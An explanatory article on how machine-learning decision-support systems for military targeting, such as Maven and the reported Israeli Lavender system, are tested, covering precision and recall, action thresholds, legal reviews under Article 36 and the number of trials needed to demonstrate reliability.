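# Testing machine learning for military decisions: trials, war games and the reliability needed before use

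## What the systems do and what testing means

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person must make. It may mark a vehicle on a satellite image as a probable missile launcher, or rank the aircraft that could reach that launcher in time. Any output that a person can accept, change or reject counts as a recommendation, whether it is a target, a plan, a warning or a paragraph of advice. Autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves, are a different class, although some test rules cover both.

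Headquarters have used computers to sort information for decades, but many newer systems depend on machine learning. Engineers fit a mathematical model to a large set of examples instead of writing out the rules, and the model then handles new cases. Testing such a system means finding out, before commanders rely on it, how often its recommendations are right and whether its users make better decisions with it than without it.

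### Maven Smart System

American staffs do much of this work on Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative to bring AI to the armed forces. The platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and a user can go from a spotted object to a strike order on the same screen. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

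Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as space. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Every combatant command now uses it, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, in October.

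NATO (2026) announced that its own version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, after a year of tests that included several exercises. The alliance's accreditation board also cleared it for the classified network, but that clearance concerns security and does not measure how often the system's detections are right. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, which relays a Reuters report.

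In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon ordered leaders to turn Maven into a program of record, which is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own budget line. The stated aims of the change included rigorous testing and evaluation (DefenseScoop, 2026). Tens of thousands of people were already using the system.

### One decision, from sensor to order

Suppose a corps headquarters is looking for mobile missile launchers. A satellite image arrives on the platform beside radar tracks and older reports. Putting them all on one map is a large engineering job, but ordinary software can do it. A machine-learning model then examines the image and draws a box around each object it labels as a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief told a conference that commanders, who used to wait hours for new imagery, now get it in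 minutes with the detections already marked.

The staff now has to identify the object, determine its position, rule out anything that is not a lawful target, set priorities and assign a unit to fire. This sequence comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For the last step, an algorithm in the platform proposes and ranks the available aircraft or guns, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not specify whether engineers wrote the ranking rule or a model learned it from data, which a tester would need to know because the two require different tests.

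Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to produce text, have a less fixed place in the sequence. CSIS cites a recent book in which a former Maven technology chief said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop options and find patterns across thousands of detections. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić*, citing the BBC's unnamed sources, adds that the models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The officer who approves a strike may therefore be reading one model's summary of objects that another model labelled.

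The request then goes up the chain of command, the commander approves or refuses it, and the order goes out through the same software. Sensors monitor the outcome. If the analyst has accepted a box around a fuel truck as a launcher, the strike will hit the fuel truck even if every later step works perfectly. Testers therefore need test results for each model and for the whole process.

Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This is a striking gain in efficiency, but the comparison covers only output and staff numbers. It does not measure the share of detections that were correct, which can fall even as efficiency rises.

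### Classifiers, planners and language models

A classifier assigns each object it examines to a category, such as launcher, truck or nothing of interest. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. Each object has a true category that someone could in principle check in person, so a tester can score the classifier against images that experts have already labelled. This method is clear, although decoys and poor images make the labels uncertain.

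Planning systems generate or rank courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission, including forces, timing and routes. A system may recommend an aircraft that lacks the fuel, perhaps because its figures were two days old. It may also produce a workable plan that is bad for a reason its scoring rule leaves out. For example, the plan that destroys the most launchers may use up the reserve that the commander wanted to keep. Testers have no correct answer to compare a plan with, because once the commander chooses one option, nobody sees how the others would have turned out. They can check whether each plan is feasible, ask experienced planners to rank the same options, or play the options out in a simulation, though the result is only as good as the simulation.

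Language models produce free text, in which a false statement can read as fluently as a true one. A summary may include a bridge that no report mentions, or leave out the one report that mattered. Two different summaries may both be good, so a tester cannot just match the text against a stored answer. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) had Microsoft Copilot summarise a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well, though its answers on other military tasks were more mixed. They tested only one assistant, informally, and its model is now old. The paper is useful for the kinds of fault it describes, but it gives no error rate for current systems.

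### The basic measures

One example can illustrate most of the definitions. A classifier examines 10,000 vehicles in a desert, 100 of which are launchers. It flags 585 vehicles, 90 of which are launchers.

The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines: here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of the real cases that the system finds, here 90 of 100 launchers, or 90%. Precision is the share of its positive identifications that are correct, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, defines the last two in the same way:

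recall = true positives / (true positives + missed cases)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

A classifier with 90% recall sounds dependable, and yet five of every six boxes on this analyst's screen surround something else. The base rate is the cause. The classifier wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless vehicles, but there are 9,900 of them. If r stands for recall, f for that false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, then

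precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

At a military depot where one vehicle in five is a launcher, the same classifier's precision rises from 15% to about 82%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of the test data. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, can mislead even more. In the desert, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for this classifier.

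Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each label. Raising the minimum score at which the software draws a box usually improves precision and lowers recall, so the choice of threshold depends on whether a false alarm or a missed launcher is worse. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If 200 vehicles each have a score of 80%, about 160 of them should be launchers. If only 100 are, an analyst who trusts the scores will approve too many. Good calibration isn't enough, because if 1% of the vehicles in a desert were launchers, a model that gave every vehicle a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated overall but would find none of them.

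All these figures apply to the conditions in which they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of use and those in the training or test data, as when a detector trained on summer images has to find launchers under snow.

### Kinds of test

Verification checks a system against its specification. If the contract requires a label within ten seconds and 90% recall on a given set of images, verification tests whether the system meets both requirements. Validation checks whether the system serves its intended use, for example whether a staff using it finds launchers before they move. A system can pass verification and fail validation when the specification left out something that matters in the field, such as smoke.

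Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" differently. Their validation dataset is the data they use to tune a model during development. A model's good results on this data are weak evidence that it will do well elsewhere, because the developers adjusted it until it did well there. Testers prefer an independent test dataset, which they withhold from the developer and use only to judge the finished model.

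Developmental testing takes place while the system is being built, to find faults and check the system against its specification. Engineers might run a detector over thousands of labelled images on the contractor's computers. Operational testing puts the system in front of typical users under realistic conditions, to learn whether it works for its mission. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, instructors are preparing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, so a fair operational test would use soldiers with about that much instruction and not let the developers operate the system. The testers then measure the performance of the human-machine team, meaning the system and its users together. A team with a good classifier can still perform poorly if its users show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's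 output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

Such tests take place in three kinds of event, which people often confuse. A computer simulation calculates events from equations and rules. In its pure form, nobody makes a decision during the run, so analysts can repeat it a thousand times and change one input at a time. In a war game, people's decisions shape a simulated conflict and no real forces move. Umpires, sometimes with help from a computer model, decide the results of the players' moves, which wargamers call adjudication. In an exercise, real staffs or units rehearse with their own equipment and procedures.

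Each form of testing yields different evidence. A war game can show how advice changes a commander's choice, while an exercise can reveal that the advice arrives too late because the network is slow. Real events often mix the forms. The Scarlet Dragon series, for example, begins with basic simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The evidence also depends on what the software does in the event. In the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, by NATO's account, Maven automated the script and the opposing force's responses. This tested how well Maven helps the organisers, and is much weaker evidence of how well it would advise a commander.

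### Why learned software is harder to test

A coded rule might flag any vehicle longer than twelve metres that has stopped within a kilometre of a known launch site. A tester can read that rule, question it, and try vehicles just above and just below twelve metres. Machine-learning systems instead infer their rules from data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In a modern vision model, those rules are spread across a great many numerical parameters, and no engineer can point to the line of code that identifies a launcher. If most launchers in the training images stood on paved roads, the model may have learned to detect the road. The tester cannot discover this by reading the program, and has to suspect it and collect images of launchers on sand to check.

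A system that succeeds on familiar cases may still fail on unfamiliar ones. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance fell when the weather shifted, and that they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. The account shows that the problem occurs but gives no figures for its size. An enemy will also try to defeat the detector with new paint, nets and decoys. The Department of Defense requires independent test data to deliberately include unusual cases, but a dataset can include only those that somebody thought of or happened to record.

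Outputs may also vary. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result applies to the trained version that was tested, not to the design in general. Once trained, a classifier will usually give the same image the same label each time, but language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, its list of documents worth summarising had changed for no apparent reason. Testers therefore have to ask the same question many times, because one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

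The model inside a product may even change while the product keeps its name. Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic, until a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that, in October 2026, Palantir's technology chief said models from xAI, OpenAI and Google had replaced Claude, along with some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He added that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He was speaking about his own company's product, and test results for Claude would not show whether he is right, because a different model can make different mistakes on the same reports.

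These difficulties shape the order of a careful test programme. It starts by setting how reliable the system must be, for which task and in what conditions. Testers then calculate how many trials could show that reliability. They examine the model and the software around it, using separate methods for language models. War games bring in people who must decide against a thinking opponent, and exercises add real staffs and networks. Testers also have to measure what users do with recommendations when time is short, and commanders have to settle in advance whether to act on advice that nobody has time to check. The decision to field the system draws on all of this, and monitoring continues for as long as the system is in service.

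## Setting the reliability requirement

Suppose a supplier tells a headquarters that its launcher detector is "90 percent accurate". Before accepting or rejecting the detector, the headquarters also needs to know the task, the kind of error the figure counts, the test conditions, and the alternatives to the detector.

An error rate that is acceptable when a system puts objects on an analyst's list for a second look may be disastrous when it nominates them for a strike. The requirement should also account for the conditions of use, including terrain, weather, decoys and the base rate of real targets. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems tells test organisations to define what makes a test adequate, for example by measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operating environment. The requirement also depends on the alternative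 to using the system. A detector that finds 60% of launchers is worse than an analyst who finds 80%, but it is valuable if no analyst is free to look.

### One classifier, several percentages

Suppose a set of satellite images shows 1,000 objects, 20 of them launchers. A classifier with 90% recall finds 18 of the launchers. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 objects, it raises 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 flagged objects are then launchers, so precision is about 27%. Overall accuracy is still about 95%, because the classifier correctly leaves 931 objects unflagged. A supplier could accurately quote the recall, the precision or the overall accuracy to describe this classifier.

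"90 percent accurate" is just as elastic. Each of the following results on the same 1,000 objects could carry the label.

| What the 90% refers to | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, with a 5% false-alarm rate | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Precision, with the same recall | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy, in a bad case | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The system in the bottom row is useless, because its 100 mistakes include every launcher.

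A requirement therefore has to limit both kinds of error. Otherwise the developer can meet it by changing the minimum score at which the detector flags an object. A usable requirement might specify daytime images of desert, with one launcher in every 50 objects and with nets and decoys in use. It might then require the detector to find at least 90% of the launchers and flag no more than one in 1,000 harmless objects, and require analysts who use it to do better on both counts than analysts who do not. For the objects above, this would allow about one false alarm alongside 18 correctly flagged launchers, although testers would need a great many harmless objects to show that the false alarm rate is that low.

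### When a recommendation is good enough to act on

Whether one false alarm in 1,000 is too strict or too lax depends on what the commander does when the system flags something, and on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a missed detection. A short calculation gives the exact relationship.

Let p be the probability that the recommendation is right, for instance that the flagged object really is a launcher. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong action (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a wrong omission (a false negative), each measured as the extra harm compared with the correct decision. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

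p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives the action threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either of them in money.

If software warns an air base of incoming missiles, a wrong alert sends people to the shelters for 20 minutes, while a missed missile may kill dozens of them. If the commander judges a miss 99 times worse than a false alert, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, so the base should sound the alarm on quite weak evidence. Most alerts near that threshold will be false, though. People who have run to a shelter 30 times for nothing may stop running, so each false alert can do more harm as they accumulate.

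The threshold also depends on the action that follows an alert, not on the software. If the same alert prompts a battery to fire an interceptor at a radar track that might be an airliner, a wrong launch could be as bad as a missed missile, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

Now suppose the flagged object is a vehicle parked beside houses. A wrong strike would kill a family in a truck, while wrongly holding fire would leave a launcher that the staff may find again tomorrow. If the commander judges the wrong strike to be 20 times worse, the threshold for striking is 20 / 21, or about 95%. If it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99%. A flag from the classifier above has a 27% chance of being right, which is enough to justify another look, because looking takes little effort, but is far too low to justify a strike.

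That second look would have to be very accurate. Suppose an analyst examines the 67 flagged objects and confirms 90% of the real launchers. For 95% of the confirmed targets to be real launchers, she could wrongly confirm only about one in 60 of the harmless objects. This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If a tarpaulin over a long truck fools both of them, her agreement adds little.

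The calculation needs a trustworthy probability for each recommendation, because a batch that is right 95% of the time on average may contain individual recommendations with only a 60% chance of being right. It also cannot determine how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed target, which is a moral and military judgement that engineers should not make alone. It can show what judgement a decision to strike implies. A headquarters that strikes when a recommendation has a 90% chance of being right is treating a wrong strike as no more than nine times as bad as a missed target, even if nobody there has thought of it that way.

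### Four standards for the whole system

The threshold applies to a single recommendation. Whoever approves the whole system needs a broader standard. The four main candidates are a fixed number, parity with trained humans, better outcomes for the human-machine team, and an acceptable worst case.

A fixed number is useful because a programme office can write it into a contract, a tester can check it, and nobody can quietly relax it after seeing the results. But it suits only one mix of objects and one judgement of how serious each kind of error is. A limit that makes sense for a desert with few launchers may be needlessly strict at a depot full of them. A developer whose payment depends on the number will also concentrate on whatever raises it, and may neglect launchers under nets because those in plain view count for just as much.

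Comparison with trained humans solves part of this problem because the human baseline changes with the conditions. Cloud that hampers the detector also hampers the analyst. This standard is hard to dismiss because commanders will identify targets with or without the software. If analysts are wrong one time in ten and the software one time in twenty, rejecting the software for its imperfections will get people killed. An Israeli intelligence officer makes a related argument in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of targeting in Gaza. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

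Comparing software with human analysts requires a measured human error rate, of the kind the US Air Force collected in its trials, rather than a guess. Even at the same error rate, software can make many more mistakes because it can nominate more targets. If analysts wrongly identify one target in 20 and nominate 100 a year, they make about five mistakes, while software with the same error rate and 10,000 nominations makes about 500. The mistakes may also differ in kind, since a group of analysts will disagree about a strange object, while every copy of a model will mislabel it in the same way.

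A commander ultimately wants to know whether the staff does better with the software than without it. Testing this catches failures that the other tests miss, such as an excellent detector that users ignore or a mediocre one that they trust too much. The Department of Defense manual moves toward this standard by requiring operational tests to cover how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

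Outcomes are hard to observe, however. After a strike on a building, a staff may never learn who was inside. Testers also have to define "better", since a staff that produces more targets has improved only if the targets are right. The result also applies only to the people tested, so a team of veterans may show a benefit that newly trained operators would not get.

The argument for judging a system by its worst acceptable harm is that one rare failure can outweigh many small benefits. A planning aid that saves ten minutes on 999 days and sends a convoy into a minefield on the thousandth still has an excellent average record. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly from within the Pentagon's AI office, takes a moderate version of this approach. A system passes if there are grounds for sufficient confidence that it will achieve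 its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, "without introducing unacceptable risks". The framework defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability, and accepts that no system is free of it.

One practical advantage is that a limit on harm can hold even if the model performs worse than the test suggested. A headquarters can cap the number of nominations per day, or allow the software to nominate vehicles but never people. But testers can examine only the disasters that someone has imagined, and rare ones are the hardest to measure. Failing to act can also be disastrous, as the missile example shows, so a rule that considered only the harm from acting would ban every useful warning system. Someone must also decide what counts as "unacceptable", which is the central judgement in the rule. Kapusta and colleagues require a risk assessment but let developers choose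 the method, which makes the framework adaptable but the results hard to compare.

These standards work better together. Worst-case harm should determine which uses are forbidden. For the remaining uses, the decision to field the system should depend on the team's outcomes with it, compared with the staff's unaided performance. Fixed numbers provide a cheap first test that the model must pass before anyone spends money on further testing.

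### What the law of war requires

The law of war sets duties for attackers rather than a test of expected cost. They must take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm and must presume that people are civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2024) explains in its analysis of Israel's digital targeting tools. These duties are in Articles 57 and 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an officer with an hour to spare and a drone overhead has to use both, though one under rocket fire may not have that chance.

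Both rules limit what a reliability figure can justify. Even if a recommendation meets a 95% threshold, the commander must still make any feasible check that might catch an error. A suspicion score also cannot reverse the presumption that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch objects that systems that rate a whole population create presumptions that people are military objectives, when the law presumes they are civilians. This objection is strongest when the decision rests on the score alone. If an analyst uses the score only to decide where to look, and then builds a case from other evidence, the presumption of civilian status can survive.

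One reason the law sets no required percentage is that a single figure would have to apply both to an officer with a day to check a target and to one with a minute. The duty also concerns what a particular attacker could find out about a particular target, while an accuracy rate describes a large group of cases. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a correct identification. A 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of civilians who lose their protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. States broadly accept this principle but contest key parts of it, so two competent lawyers could disagree on whether the software had identified the same man correctly. Even an undisputed identification does not make a strike lawful, because the expected harm to civilians nearby may still be excessive.

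Article 36 of the same protocol comes closest to a legal requirement to test before use. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (quoted in Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). A review can therefore approve a weapon with conditions, as well as approve or reject it outright. A reviewer might allow a vehicle detector in open desert but forbid it in towns.

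More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews, according to a count cited by Buchan. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires them. Buchan counts Israel among the states that review weapons, and Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, however, the United States has used review procedures without joining the protocol, "unlike Israel". The Geneva Conventions, which bind both countries, oblige states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. Buchan reads this as requiring a legal review before a new weapon enters service, though a narrower one than Article 36 demands.

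The protocol does not define a weapon, means or method of warfare, so it is unclear whether any of this covers software that only makes recommendations. On a narrow reading, a program that draws boxes on images needs no review because it hurts nobody. A post published by the ICRC (2022) argues instead that states should review all "technologies of warfare", because technologies that are not weapons can affect an armed force's capabilities as much as its choice of weapons does.

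The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by the legal scholars Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, favours a functional approach, in which a state asks what the system does and whether international law regulates that function. A payroll program would not need a review, but a program that nominates targets would, because the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants govern that task. This seems the better reading because a false label can misdirect a strike whether or not the software meets the definition of a weapon. However, the approach is still a proposal, and states are free to ignore it.

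Even a willing reviewer depends on the testers. Goussac and Liivoja point out that a review requires foreseeing the system's effects in normal use, which is difficult with such opaque software. The manufacturer may hold most of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can keep it from the state. They also note that developers keep changing these systems, so a single review at purchase is poorly suited to them.

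### The 90 percent claimed for Lavender

Six unnamed officers described Lavender, an Israeli intelligence system, to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. They said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. By their account, Lavender was an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, when the army approved sweeping use of its lists because a check had found the system 90% accurate.

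Intelligence personnel carried out that check. Ynetnews likewise attributes the conclusion to the intelligence unit, which was under heavy pressure to deliver targets. Neither account mentions an independent tester. The personnel manually examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. Random selection is a strength, and several hundred cases are enough for a rough estimate. Since everyone in the sample had been flagged, the 90% figure measures precision and not how many militants Lavender missed.

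It also applies only to the cut-off score in force when the personnel drew the sample. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that they attacked at a lower cut-off on days without enough targets, and that the number of people marked depended on where they set it. When the definition of an operative was broad, he said, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the cut-off usually lowers precision, and in a population this large, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can lower it noticeably. If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were errors, then 3,700 people were wrongly marked, or about 0.16% of the non-operatives in a territory of 2.3 million. If that rate had doubled while the number of correct identifications stayed the same, precision would have fallen from 90% to about 82%.

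The weakest part of the claim is the meaning of "correct". According to the magazine, the personnel checked for affiliation with Hamas. The same article elsewhere treats the other 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing, a much narrower category than affiliation because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker as correctly identified. The published accounts do not show which definition they used.

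Human Rights Watch infers from a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, learned from a set of known suspects and a much larger set of unlabelled people. A model can learn from such data, but developers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate directly from them because they contain no confirmed civilians.

A strike based on a correct label could still kill the wrong person. B. said that a marked man had often given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and that the strike then killed whoever had the phone. Checking a list of names for affiliation would not reveal this mistake.

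No account gives a human baseline. The officers who defended the system argued instead that war leaves no time to build a case against every junior militant, and that such men were not worth the effort. Some described checking each target for about 20 seconds. But acting at 90% makes sense only if a wrong strike is at most nine times as bad as a missed target. If the target hardly matters, missing him does little harm, so the required probability goes up. One source called these men "garbage targets", and the strikes hit them at home with their families, so it is difficult to justify acting at 90%.

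The Israel Defense Forces reject the whole account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. A longer explanation by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says the database is not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for targeting him. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify each target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

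Outsiders cannot fully resolve the conflict. The British defence institute RUSI judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody could establish how much of the reporting was true without full access to the IDF's systems. US spokesman John Kirby said that the United States had not verified the report either (Reuters, carried by Dawn). Wide coverage does not confirm the report, because the magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Some evidence does come from Israeli officers speaking under their own authority. In the 2023 presentation, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. His account is hard to reconcile with the statement to the Guardian, although he insisted that people made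 the final decisions.

The relevant error rate also depends on how much people checked Lavender's output, which is disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz as saying that the point of such systems, as described, is to expand the list of targets, not refine it. If that is right, Lavender's own precision largely determined how many wrong people were on the list. If the IDF is right, the relevant figure is the error rate after checks by analysts, intelligence officers and commanders. The IDF has published no accuracy figure for Lavender, and its explanation gives no error rate for the whole process.

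### Published thresholds

No military appears to have published a minimum accuracy for software that recommends targets or courses of action. The evidence is firmest for the United States, where the Department of Defense manual requires a programme's test strategy to include accuracy, precision, recall and other measures suited to the mission. The manual sets no minimum for any of them, and each programme defines the performance its model must reach. The manual does not apply to generative AI, including language models.

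Other armed forces may have numbers in classified documents or contracts. Keeping them secret is reasonable, since an enemy who knew a detector's error limits could plan decoys around them. A single number for every task would also be wrong for most tasks. But a force can still publish how it sets its thresholds, and tell its own commanders which number it chose, which error it applies to, and what the testers counted as correct.

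## How many trials it takes to show reliability

Suppose a headquarters requires a detector to find at least 90% of the launchers in daytime images of desert. Testers show it ten launchers and it finds all ten. A detector that finds only 80% of launchers would also find all ten about one time in nine, so the result is weak evidence that the detector meets the requirement. A short calculation shows how many trials would be convincing.

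### Trials without a failure

Let R be the system's reliability, the chance that it handles a randomly drawn case correctly. If the trials are independent, the system passes two in a row with probability R × R, and n in a row with probability R^n. A system that falls short of the requirement should have little chance of passing by luck. At 95% confidence, testers accept a chance of at most 5%, so n must satisfy

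R^n ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(R)

For 90% reliability, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.1054, or 28.4, which testers round up to 29 trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to software that estimates whether shoppers are old enough to buy restricted goods. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95% confidence, with a further column for a test that allows one failure.

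| Reliability to show | Trials, no failures | Trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The requirement determines what counts as a trial. For recall, each trial is a real launcher, so if launchers make up 1% of vehicles, testers have to collect about 2,900 vehicles to get 29 launchers. To show that a detector flags no more than one in 1,000 harmless objects, they must run it on 2,995 harmless objects without a false alarm.

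The formula can also be rearranged to give the reliability testers can claim after n trials without a failure, which is (1 − confidence)^(1/n). For 20 independent problems at 95% confidence, that is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. A supplier can claim a higher reliability from the same trials by quietly lowering the confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of learned control policies, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show 95% reliability at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95% confidence. A requirement should therefore specify both the reliability and the confidence.

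Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the formula as a rule of thumb because some cases are harder than others. This uneven difficulty matters a great deal if testers pick the cases by hand, but it is not a problem if they draw cases at random from the conditions of use, since every draw then has the same average chance of failure.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A detector with 99% reliability has only a 55% chance of passing 59 trials in a row, and it would need 99.8% reliability to have a 90% chance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calculates the number of test cases from the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. A longer test that allows a few failures can reduce both risks.

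### When some trials fail

Testers have to set the number of permitted failures before they start. If they add trials after each failure until the total looks good, a poor system gets extra chances to pass.

Once failures occur, a confidence interval shows which reliabilities fit the results. The detector in the earlier desert example found 90 of 100 launchers. The textbook method takes the observed 90% and adds a margin on each side, but the margin shrinks to zero when nothing fails, as though five clean trials proved perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that this method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 cases. Among the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. With x successes in n trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the calculation is

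centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²) = 91.92 / 103.84 = 88.5%

margin = z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²) = 1.96 × √9.96 / 103.84 = 6.0 points

The detector scored exactly 90%, but the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the test has not shown that its true recall is at least 90%. If it had found 18 of 20 launchers, the interval would be 70% to 97%. Only real launchers count toward the sample size for recall. In Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), a text classifier with 88% recall has an interval about 24 points wide with 30 real cases and about 7 points wide with 300.

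A system that barely meets its requirement takes many trials to test. If a detector's true recall is 91% and the requirement is 90%, testers need roughly 2,400 launchers to have an even chance of showing that it passes.

Testers also have to record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs that merge the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. In a simulation by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, age-checking software with a threshold that caught all 600 minors in the test also flagged about 29% of the adults. The researchers had chosen the threshold after seeing the results, which they warn can make a system look better than it is.

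### Many outputs on a few problems

Software can produce outputs much faster than testers can devise problems. Suppose a planning system offers 50 courses of action for each of 20 problems. That makes 1,000 outputs, but if the system misreads a river as a road in one problem, all 50 of its plans may fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

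Here m is the number of outputs per problem and ρ is the correlation between the results of two outputs on the same problem. A ρ of 0 means that the outputs succeed or fail independently, and a ρ of 1 means that they all succeed or all fail together. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the variance of correlated results. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

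If ρ, the correlation between outputs on the same problem, is 0.5, the design effect for 50 outputs per problem is 25.5, so 1,000 outputs on 20 problems are equivalent to about 39 independent trials. More outputs on the same problems would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent trials can't exceed the number of problems divided by ρ, which here is 40. With the same ρ, the limit would also be about 40 for the roughly 6,000 machine solutions to about 20 problems in US Air Force trials.

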